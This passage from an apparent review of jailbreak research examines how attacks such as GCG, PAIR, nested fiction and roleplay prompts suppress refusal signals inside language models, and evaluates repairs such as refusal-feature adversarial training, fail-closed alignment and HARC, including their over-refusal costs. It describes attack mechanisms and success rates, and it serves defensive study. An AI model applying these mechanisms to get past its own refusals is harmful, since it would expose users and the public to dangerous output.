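| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Request reworded by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rewording inside a harmless task (ReNeLLM) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Request encoded in a programming task (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
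| Search for readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Automatically varied templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the agreement signal, but in their own figures only the three attacks that place the request inside a story or a programming task clearly did both. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head fully active and also switched on the agreement head, so the two signals competed. GPTFuzz mostly silenced the refusal head and barely affected the agreement head.

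The pattern also depended on the model. ReNeLLM reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.38 in Llama-2 7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B, which other developers fine-tuned from a Llama model. The GCG result also differs from what Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen, where a suffix suppressed the main refusal heads. The two teams used different models and suffixes, and one head may not represent all the heads that contribute to refusal.

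These figures describe activity but don't show what it causes. To learn whether a fully active refusal head still matters during a GCG attack, a researcher would have to change the head's activity and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Explaining one attack at a time

If attacks differ this much, it may be better to explain each success separately. Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA to do this by searching for the smallest set of changes to a model's activations that makes a successful attack fail. Each change adjusts one sparse-autoencoder feature at one token.

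1. Run the plain request, which the model refuses, and the successful attack on the same request.
2. Match each token in the attack with a token in the plain request.
3. For every token and feature, estimate how much copying the feature's value from the refused run would move the model's first-word prediction towards refusal.
4. Make the change with the best estimate.
5. Recalculate all the estimates and repeat until the model refuses or the method reaches a limit.

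Testing every possible change would take far too long, so the third step uses a first-order estimate. LOCA measures the KL divergence between the first-word predictions in the two runs, then calculates how quickly it would change as each feature grew stronger. Multiplying this slope by the difference in the feature's value gives the estimate:

estimated change = slope × (value in refused run − value in attack).

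Suppose the library's assistant refuses a plain question about an ending but answers the same question when it is part of an attack. The features at one token might look like this.

| Feature | Value in attack | Value in refused run | Slope | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an ending | 1 | 4 | −0.50 | −1.5 |
| Request for a list | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.6 |
| Friendly greeting | 5 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.1 |

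The greeting differs most between the runs but hardly affects the prediction. LOCA would restore the first feature, because that reduces the divergence most. It would then recalculate the slopes to allow for interactions, since the request for a list may matter more or less once the first feature is back.

On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. It needed about nine on Gemma-3-27B, ten on Qwen3-8B and twelve on Gemma-2-2B, though only from certain layers onwards. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the same task, often failed even after 20 changes. Those methods average the slopes over all tokens and choose all their changes at once.

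When Kumar and Ahuja ablated LOCA on Gemma-2-2B, it did worse if it chose all the changes at the start, and worse still if it also averaged the slopes. The features that restore refusal therefore depend on the token and on what has already changed. The comparison with earlier methods is somewhat biased towards LOCA, because most of the measures use the same first-word prediction that LOCA optimizes. However, the judge that read whole responses also ranked LOCA first.

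### What one explanation looks like

Kumar and Ahuja analyzed in detail one attack that told Llama-3.1-8B to act as if it were in a special mode with fewer restrictions, and asked how to obtain weapons illegally. They restored refusal with two changes in layer 11, strengthening a feature that is normally active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active after requests for computer code. They concluded that the attack had suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming work.

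The same attack was much harder to explain in layer 3, where it took five changes to make the model refuse. Four of them weakened features that seemed to represent harmless or generic text. The fifth strengthened the harmless-question feature, which Kumar and Ahuja believed they had misinterpreted.

Their reading of the first change in layer 3 is also doubtful. The change occurred at a word in an instruction to invent missing information, and they took it as evidence that the model treated such invention as harmless. But they describe the feature itself as active on generic text with no clear pattern. The patch shows that the feature affected the prediction, while they based their explanation mostly on the word where it appeared.

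Some of the difficulty comes from the autoencoders. LOCA can only choose from the features that an autoencoder provides, so a different autoencoder could give a different explanation of the same attack. Kumar and Ahuja found the features for Llama easier to interpret than those for Gemma-2-2B, probably because the Llama autoencoder's training data included chats. The estimated effects are also less accurate in early layers. Across seven layers of Llama, they had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects, and the errors were largest in layer 3.

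LOCA is also limited by its first-word test. When a refusal and a harmful answer start with the same word, LOCA has almost nothing to correct, so it is least reliable for attacks that allow an initial refusal or dictate the first word.

Even when the changes that LOCA finds restore refusal, they may not be the reason the attack worked. LOCA picks the best change at each step, so it may not find the smallest possible set, and several different sets might restore refusal equally well.

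### Are there always directions that escape refusal?

LOCA starts from an attack that has already succeeded. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) asked why such attacks exist. They looked for what they call refusal-escape directions, which are small changes to a harmful request that make the model more willing to answer but leave the harmful meaning intact.

The model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before the first layer, and these vectors together form its numerical input. Let g be the direction in which changing this input most increases the tendency to answer, and let u be a direction of length 1 that changes its harmful meaning. Removing the part of g that lies along u gives the escape direction:

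R = g − (g · u) u.

If g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then R = (0, 4). Moving along R makes an answer more likely without changing the request's meaning. If R were zero for every harmful request, small changes could weaken refusal only by changing what the request meant.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model cannot remove every escape direction and remain equally helpful. The proof treats the model's calculations as analytic functions, smooth functions whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. Removing the escape directions exactly for harmful requests would therefore also determine what the same parts of the model do on harmless ones. If good answers to harmless requests need those parts to do something else, no choice of weights can both remove the escape directions and keep the model equally helpful.

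That result assumes that the two demands conflict, and it concerns only exact removal. A model could still have escape directions too weak for any practical attack to use.

Chen and colleagues also studied five models and five attacks, with 100 pairs of refused requests and successful attacks for each combination. They gradually blended the numerical form of each refused request into that of its attack. Many blends led the model to give a harmful answer before the halfway point, some within the first 5%. Almost all the movement towards answering was along the escape direction.

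But they had no direct measure of harmful meaning, so as a stand-in for u they used the direction that most affected the model's tendency to answer the original request. This choice made the escape direction zero at the start. It would then appear whenever the attack changed which directions affected the answer, whether or not the meaning stayed the same. The blends are also not real text, so an attacker who can only type a prompt could not use them. The experiments fit the theory, but they don't test its central claim that attacks preserve meaning while escaping refusal.

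### Can local explanations add up to a general diagnosis?

Three studies together suggest that many attacks succeed by changing what information from the rest of the prompt reaches a few template tokens just before the answer. Kumar and Ahuja found that LOCA's changes in layer 3 of Llama were mostly at tokens from the request. By layer 15, they were most often at the template tokens, and most of the others were at punctuation. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes act through the template tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect whether the model will refuse.

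Successful attacks get past refusal in different ways. A suffix can draw the model's attention away from a request that earlier activations still mark as harmful. A fictional or programming task can make the request look safe in every layer. In He and colleagues' data, some attacks left the refusal head active but also strengthened agreement. Restoring the harm signal should help most against attacks that suppress it, and may do little when refusal is active but outweighed by agreement.

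LOCA works even when tokens are matched at random, which is evidence for a shared mechanism. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a refused request carry a similar safety signal, so almost any of them can supply the replacement. If they are right, the signal that restores refusal may be fairly general, and there is less reason to trust explanations that depend on particular words.

Nobody has reported the test needed to combine local explanations. Researchers could run LOCA on many attacks, group the results by the features it changes, and check whether features found on some attacks restore refusal on held-out ones. If they do so across groups, that would support a general diagnosis, while success only within each group would support separate mechanisms. The existing evidence is too uneven to decide between these, because Kumar and Ahuja could include only attacks that succeeded on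 each model, and they interpreted just one of them in detail.

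## How do the parts of a roleplay prompt combine to prevent refusal?

Kumar and Ahuja explained individual attacks that had already succeeded. Chowdhury and colleagues instead built roleplay prompts from interchangeable parts and traced each part's effect on the model's activations and answer. Their study combined attack ablation, counterfactual prompts and changes to activations. They conclude that a model can still register a request as harmful during roleplay, but this information has much less influence by the time the model starts to answer. The evidence that the parts of the prompt reinforce one another is good, though the evidence about how they do so inside the model is weaker.

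### Eight versions of each request

Each roleplay prompt has three parts: a persona for the model, a scenario that contains the request, and closing instructions that set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four such prompts and tested all eight combinations of parts for each, from the plain request to the full prompt.

They ran these versions on 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. They tested three older models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and Qwen3-14B, from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 labelled each of the 58,496 responses as a refusal, a harmful answer or neither.

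Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart, written by hand, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. Both requests go into the same roleplay prompt, so any difference in the model's activations must come from the requests.

The experiment used 32 pairs of requests to find the components of Llama that mattered, 128 to check them and 258 for the final test. A component that looks important on the first 32 pairs only by chance should have little effect on the last 258.

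### How the parts reinforce one another

The full roleplay prompts removed nearly all refusals. Average refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 0–10.4%.

Some of the starting refusal rates are too low. For three of the models, they come from a search for refusal phrases, which gave Gemma a rate of 52.7% on plain AdvBench requests. In the eight-version experiment, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, Gemma's rate was 98.8%. Most of the before-and-after comparisons also removed a system message when they added the roleplay text, which could have contributed to the fall in refusals. The eight-version experiment treated the system message the same way throughout, and average refusal in the three older models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

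Across all four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4 points. The rates for seven of the versions on the three older models show how much a part's effect depends on what else is in the prompt.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful answers |
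|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Persona | 17.6 |
| Scenario | 19.3 |
| Instructions | 26.4 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 |
| Persona, scenario and instructions | 80.2 |

*Percent of requests, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.*

Adding each part alone to the plain request raises the rate of harmful answers by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 points. If these increases simply added up, the full prompt would get harmful answers to 35.5% of requests, less than half the actual rate. Most of the gap appears with just the scenario and instructions. Addition would give 31.8% for this pair, but the actual rate was 65.8%, an interaction of 34 points (35 across all four models). Even if each part multiplied the odds of a harmful answer, these averages would give only about 35% for the pair.

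Removing one part at a time from the full prompt would also make the persona look less important than it is. Removing the persona lowers the rate by only 14.4 points, but adding it to the scenario when the instructions are missing raises the rate by 31.2 points. The persona and the instructions seem to be partial substitutes, because either one makes the scenario much more effective. This would also explain why the interaction between scenario and instructions across the four models was +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it.

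Counting only refusals would hide some of these differences. The models refused about as often with the persona and scenario (23.6% of requests) as with the scenario and instructions (23.7%), but they gave many more harmful answers with the scenario and instructions. With the persona and scenario, more of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

The main uncertainty is in the labelling, because about 16% of the judgments were marked as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that even if every uncertain or neutral label were wrong in the least favourable way, adding the scenario to the instructions would still raise harmful answers by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would raise them by at least 17.9. With that much labelling error, the persona's effect and both interactions could be positive or negative. The errors are unlikely to all be in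 the least favourable direction, but the narrow sampling intervals (32.9 to 37.0 points for the larger interaction) still understate how uncertain the interactions are.

### Measuring what reaches the answer

Roleplay could work by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues compared activations in two places: at the tokens of the request, and at the template tokens just before the answer. In each place, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for their harmful counterparts. Let r be this difference for plain requests and d the difference for the same requests inside a roleplay prompt. The score is

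score = (d · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means roleplay leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of the difference remains along that direction. The score is called harmfulness retention when measured at the request and refusal transfer when measured just before the answer.

In the library example, suppose that plain questions about endings and matched questions about beginnings differ by r = (3, 4), both at the question and just before the answer. Inside a roleplay prompt, the difference is (4, 2) at the question and (1, 0) just before the answer. Harmfulness retention is then 20/25 = 0.80, and refusal transfer is 3/25 = 0.12. The assistant still distinguishes the two kinds of question as it reads them, but little of that distinction remains when it begins to answer.

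The real scores were similar. The next table compares requests on which roleplay overturned a refusal with requests that the model still refused.

| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal overturned | Refusal transfer, refusal overturned | Refusal transfer, refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

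*AdvBench requests, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.*

Harmfulness retention was nearly the same whether the attack worked or failed, differing by at most 0.063. Refusal transfer was two to three times as high when the attack failed. HarmBench requests showed the same pattern. Qwen3 scored 0.76 on harmfulness retention and 0.07 on refusal transfer, but none of its refusals survived, so it had no failed attacks to compare with the successful ones.

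Few refusals remained in the other models either. With one of the roleplay prompts, 2 of Llama's refusals remained and 331 disappeared. The gap in refusal transfer persisted when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded prompts with fewer than 20 remaining refusals and used the same plain requests as the reference for both groups.

Token order guarantees part of this result. The closing instructions come after the request, so only the persona and scenario could have reduced harmfulness retention. Low refusal transfer is also partly expected whenever an attack works, because activations just before the answer reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The two scores show where the difference fades, but not whether this causes the harmful answer.

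Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found independent support for this account in a different persona attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured activity along separate harmfulness and refusal directions, and found that the persona attack suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. PAIR, which rewords the request, did the reverse, and an attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns. The account therefore fits roleplay but not every kind of attack.

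The pattern also appeared in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where one roleplay prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. Refusal transfer averaged 0.07 when the prompt overturned a refusal and 0.17 when the model still refused. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering gave little protection, since the full prompts still got harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues measured refusal transfer before the reasoning began, so we can't tell from their scores whether the model considered the harm while reasoning.

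### Undoing a part's effect on the activations

If the weakened difference just before the answer helps to cause the harmful answer, restoring it should bring the refusal back. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing amount, r − d, to the activations at the template tokens. At the best settings, for each of the four roleplay prompts, Llama then refused every request on which the prompt had worked. For plain harmful requests, removing the component along r eliminated up to 96.8% of refusals. These are best-case results because the researchers chose the layer and strength using the same requests on which they measured the effect. In Qwen3, restoring the difference raised refusal by 99.2 points with one roleplay prompt and by 0.2 points with another.

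They then tried to undo the effect of one part of the prompt at a time. For the scenario, the procedure was as follows.

1. Average the activations at the template tokens for prompts with the scenario and for the same prompts without it.
2. Run a new prompt that contains the scenario.
3. Shift its activations towards the average without the scenario, leaving the text unchanged.
4. Check whether the model refuses, then repeat with the matched harmless request.

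The next table shows results for prompts with the scenario and instructions but no persona, averaged over two roleplay prompts and two layers per model.

| Model | Scenario undone: harmful answers | Scenario undone: harmless requests refused | Instructions undone: harmful answers | Instructions undone: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
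| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

*Changes in percentage points on 258 pairs of requests kept for testing.*

Both edits reduced harmful answers in all four models, so the activations just before the answer carry part of the attack's effect. But undoing the scenario made Gemma refuse 88.6% of harmless requests, so that edit mostly made Gemma refuse in general. Undoing the instructions in Llama and Qwen3 was much more selective.

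The effects also depended on the rest of the prompt. With the persona present, undoing the scenario still reduced harmful answers by 68.1 points in Gemma but only 14.1 in Llama, and had no clear effect in Qwen3.

The first version of the study, which covered only the three older models, included two further tests of a similar edit for the scenario. In the first, the edit raised refusal by 35.4 points at the template tokens but by only 2.9 at the last few tokens of the request. In the second, the researchers split the edit into a part along r, the ordinary difference between harmful and harmless requests, and a remainder. The whole edit raised refusal by 27.7 points in this test, the part along r by 25.3, and the remainder by 10.0. Roleplay therefore seems to act largely by weakening the signal behind ordinary refusals. This would also explain the over-refusal, since strengthening a general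 refusal signal should make the models more likely to refuse harmless requests too.

### Three attention heads in Llama

Shifting a whole activation is imprecise, so Chowdhury and colleagues looked for individual components responsible for the effect. They tested only Llama-3.1-8B, with one roleplay prompt and AdvBench requests. They ran each request with and without the roleplay scenario, then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the run without the scenario into the run with it.

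Three heads in layer 15 had the largest effect. On the 32 discovery requests, replacing all three reduced harmful answers by 81.2 points, compared with 46.9 for the best single head. On the 258 test requests, replacing all three reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points and raised refusal by 62.8. The effect was still large on the test requests, but the drop shows why separate test requests matter.

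Replacing the whole attention layer reduced harmful answers by 37.2 points, less than replacing just the three selected heads. Other heads in that layer probably reduce harmful answers, since replacing one random group of three raised them by 16.3 points. Replacing another random group reduced harmful answers by 37.2 points, but that group included one of the three selected heads.

Before the three heads were replaced, only 14.3% of responses to harmless requests in this roleplay prompt were useful, so the replacement could not reduce helpfulness much. It raised refusal of harmless requests by just 0.4 points, which looks far better than shifting whole activations, partly for that reason. GPT-5.1 labelled 31.4% of the responses to harmless requests before the replacement as harmful answers. Either the roleplay text led the model to produce harmful content that nobody had requested, or GPT-5.1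 often mislabelled responses. If it did, the rates of harmful answers to harmful requests are probably too high as well.

The reverse replacement, copying the three heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the one without it, had a much smaller effect, raising harmful answers by 20.5 points. The three heads can restore many refusals, but other parts of the model can apparently maintain refusal without them. This is one of the ways Heimersheim and Nanda expect the two directions of patching to give different results.

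### Looking for a pathway

The closing instructions seemed to act through different components. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points on the test requests. Replacing three attention heads in layer 12 reduced them by 29.5 points. Since layer 10 comes first, the MLP might work by changing what those heads do.

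To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the MLP's output while holding the three heads at their original outputs. If the effect passed through the heads, holding them fixed should have weakened it. On 32 of the checking requests, the MLP replacement reduced harmful answers by 40.6 points whether or not the heads were held fixed. Holding random heads fixed instead weakened the effect slightly, to 34.4 points. Each request counts for about 3 points, so the test could have missed a weak connection, but it doesn't support the proposed pathway.

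A search for later components that depend on the layer-15 heads also failed. Blocking changes in the MLP of the same layer reduced the heads' effect from 40.6 to 28.1 points, but so did blocking changes in a nearby MLP used as a control.

Another experiment tested whether the three layer-15 heads respond to the task the model is given. Each scenario asked the model either to explain how to carry out an activity or to analyse it. Llama refused every request to explain, but gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of the requests to analyse. Copying the heads' outputs from the explanation requests into the analysis requests reduced the rate of harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points, which is consistent with the heads responding to the task. But copying them between different wordings of the analysis request also changed the rate, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another.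 The heads therefore respond to wording as well as to the task, and nobody yet knows what they compute.

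## Do repairs aimed at the model's internals stop attacks they were not built for?

Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by editing activations, but on Gemma the edit also blocked most harmless requests. Other researchers have built repairs on similar diagnoses, mostly by training the model so that its refusals are harder for attacks to switch off.

Training of this kind can appear to succeed by teaching a model to refuse everything. In one experiment, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned six models on refusals alone, separately for each of five categories of harm. The models then refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. The training repairs described here all mix in harmless requests to prevent this.

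The results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Replaying prompts written in advance is the easiest test for a repaired model to pass. Rerunning the attack's search on the repaired model is a harder test because the search can find new prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the repair is harder still to stop.

### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, first looked for an effect that different attacks share. They tested GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of handwritten prompts from the internet on three models. All four attacks moved the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

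Yu and colleagues concluded that attacks all work by removing the refusal direction. That is probably too strong, because Chua and colleagues found that PAIR leaves the refusal direction active and suppresses the harmfulness direction instead. The two results may still be compatible. Yu and colleagues measured their refusal direction at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of harm, so it may contain both refusal and harmfulness.

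Ordinary adversarial training searches for new attacks throughout training and teaches the model to resist them, which takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues replaced the search with a simple edit:

1. Every four training steps, recalculate the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. Run the model on harmful requests, removing the direction from its activations some of the time.
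3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests helpfully, without editing its activations.

The finished model runs with nothing removed. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 requests from XSTest that look risky but are harmless. As a control, the researchers trained each model on the same data without removing the direction.

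| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten prompts | Direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 2.8 |
| | Control | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 3.6 |
| | Repair | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 7.6 |
| | Control | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 11.6 |
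| | Repair | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 10.8 |
| | Control | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| | Repair | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

*Attack success rate and over-refusal in percent, averaged over three judge models.*

Removing the direction helped more than extra practice at refusing alone, which is what the control gave the model. On Llama, for example, the control barely changed PAIR's success rate, while the repair cut it by more than half. On Gemma, the repair did no better than the control against handwritten prompts, which succeeded 9.9% of the time after either kind of training. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 0.7 points.

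Another method, latent adversarial training, searches for harmful changes to the activations without limiting them to the refusal direction. On Llama it resisted GCG better than the repair did, with 9.1% of attacks succeeding, but PAIR still succeeded 20.7% of the time. It also needed about ten times as much computation.

The training data included none of the four prompt attacks, but Yu and colleagues had used all four to reach their diagnosis, so none was fully held out. The model had also been trained to refuse with the direction removed. The over-refusal test used new XSTest requests, but the training data included other examples from that benchmark, so over-refusal could be higher on other kinds of harmless request.

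Some GCG suffixes still worked on the repaired Llama by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang. The harmless requests used to calculate the refusal direction looked very different from these prompts, and Yu and colleagues recommend using more varied language.

### Training backups for refusal

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that protecting one refusal direction isn't enough. Even if a model has several, removing one can stop the model from refusing, so the others don't work as backups. They compare this to a safety system that fails open, like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. They wanted refusal to fail closed, so that the model would keep refusing when part of the mechanism stopped working.

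In an experiment on Gemma-2-9B, FlipAttack, which reorders the words of a request, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after Qi and colleagues' training on harmful openings. The attack cut activity along the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring that activity lowered the attack's success rate to 0%, while a random change of the same size left it at 80%.

Their repair trains the model in ten rounds:

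1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to the list of directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed.
4. On harmless requests, remove nothing and train the model to keep its original predictions.

Suppose the library assistant's activation for a question about an ending is (2, 3, 6), and the first two rounds found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing both directions leaves (0, 0, 6). In the next stage of training, the assistant has to learn to refuse based on the third number alone.

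After ten rounds, Coalson and Hong kept the version of the model that best resisted attacks on 50 separate requests. They didn't use GCG to choose this version because it takes so long to run. For the main test, they reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on each repaired model and added three attacks that don't adjust to the model.

| Model | Average of six attacks | GCG | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
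|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 58.0 → 1.5 | 28 → 54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 17.5 → 1.0 | 2 → 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 59.5 → 3.0 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 40.0 → 1.0 | 0 → 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 46.0 → 2.0 | 6 → 4 |

*Attack success rate and over-refusal in percent, before and after the repair.*

The GCG results are the most convincing, because GCG was not used in training or in choosing the final model, and it could search for new suffixes against the repaired model. However, it was one of the six attacks in the original diagnosis. The repair worked least well against FlipAttack on Gemma-2-9B, where the attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

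On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, average refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4% after the repair. Each rate covers only 50 requests, and the training data included other XSTest requests. Coalson and Hong report that the repair largely avoids over-refusal, but their average compliance rate of 88.5% also includes ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell by at most 0.9 points.

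Latent adversarial training was again competitive with the repair, allowing 2.1% of attacks to succeed, averaged over all models and attacks, compared with 1.6% for the repair. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. But latent adversarial training refused 38.8% of harmless XSTest requests, far more than the repair did. Coalson and Hong left out the earlier repair by Yu and colleagues because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

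Further tests used attacks that were not part of the diagnosis. One attack tries each request 7,200 times with random changes to its spelling and capitalization. After the repair, its success rate fell from 98% to 14% on Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B. Attacks that write the start of the model's answer succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma models and Qwen after the repair, but they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B. A model that learns to refuse in several ways when reading a request doesn't necessarily learn to abandon an answer it has begun.

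Some evidence suggests that the model learned real backups. In Llama-3-8B, adding any one of three learned directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. Removing all ten directions raised attack success on harmful requests to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong instead trained a version by removing only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten of its directions raised attack success to 97%.

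That comparison is a little unfair, because the last round of the full method trains the model to refuse without those ten directions. A new search on the repaired Llama-3-8B found another direction whose removal let 17% of harmful requests through. On three other models, the figure was at most 1.5%. The backups make refusal much harder to disable, but an attacker who can edit activations may still find a way to disable it.

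Most of these models are old, but the repair also worked on Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 model from IBM. Average attack success fell from 46.0% to 1.9%, although GCG still worked on 10% of requests. The repaired model refused none of the 50 harmless XSTest requests. A simpler method that trains against the removal of one direction cut attack success further, to 0.7%, but made the model refuse 62% of the harmless requests.

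### Tying harm to refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is designed for attacks that separate a model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse. Chua and colleagues measured both signals before the answer began and again while the models wrote harmful answers. Signs of harm were strong during the answer under their persona attack and PAIR, even though PAIR had hidden these signs in the request. They were weaker when the attack had hidden the request in computer code.

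HARC therefore trains the model on both the request and the answer:

1. Calculate separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the request and for the first 32 tokens of the answer.
2. Choose between two and four layers where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct.
3. For harmful requests, train the model to be active along both directions, and to refuse.
4. For harmless requests, discourage activity along either direction and keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.
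5. Update the directions every 200 steps, since training changes the activations.

Let h be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let r be the matching figure for the refusal direction, measured at the template tokens. The penalty for a harmful request is

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r).

If h = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. Despite the method's name, the formula doesn't directly tie the two signals together, because each has its own penalty. The two directions still became more similar in the chosen layers after training, which is some evidence that the signals had become linked.

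Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four attacks. Two of them, PAIR and the code attack, had been part of the diagnosis, while persuasive rewording and nested fiction were held out. The researchers call their results attack success rates, but the numbers are average harm scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful.

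| Model | PAIR | Code | Persuasion (held out) | Nested fiction (held out) | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 → 0.06 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.01 | 0.25 → 0.01 | 10.9 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 → 0.14 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.04 | 0.64 → 0.01 | 9.1 → 2.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.24 | 0.79 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.00 | 4.8 → 6.5 | 2.0 → 7.4 |
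| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.63 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.10 | 0.21 → 0.01 | 0.4 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 14.8 |

*Harm scores from 0 to 1, and refusals of harmless requests in percent, before and after HARC.*

HARC nearly stopped both held-out attacks but worked least well on the code attack, even though that attack had helped inspire it. The diagnosis explains this, since HARC strengthens existing signals and a request hidden in code produces almost none. Chua and colleagues suggest including such requests when calculating the directions, but have not yet tried it.

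Over-refusal stayed low on the smaller models. On Qwen2.5-72B, refusals of harmless CoCoNot requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that HARC doesn't increase over-refusal. Average general-ability scores changed by less than 1.5 points, although Llama-3.1-70B lost 3.6 points on school maths problems.

Some of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. Without the penalties on the directions, but with everything else unchanged, the average harm score across PAIR, persuasion and code was 0.23 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 on Qwen2.5-7B. With the penalties, the scores were 0.12 and 0.17. Penalties on the request alone gave 0.12 and 0.15, so training on the answer as well did not make the models more robust overall. It did reduce over-refusal on Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.7% to 2.6% of XSTest requests.

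The attack prompts came from fixed public collections, so they could not be adapted to HARC. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test HARC against an attacker who knows how it works. They found that someone with access to the weights can undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### What happened to JBShield

JBShield looks for attacks in the model's activations and does not change its weights. It calculates one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak attack, and flags a prompt only if both are high. A second component adjusts the activations to make a refusal more likely. The JBShield paper reports that in one test on Llama-3-8B, no GCG-based attack succeeded, including those meant to evade JBShield.

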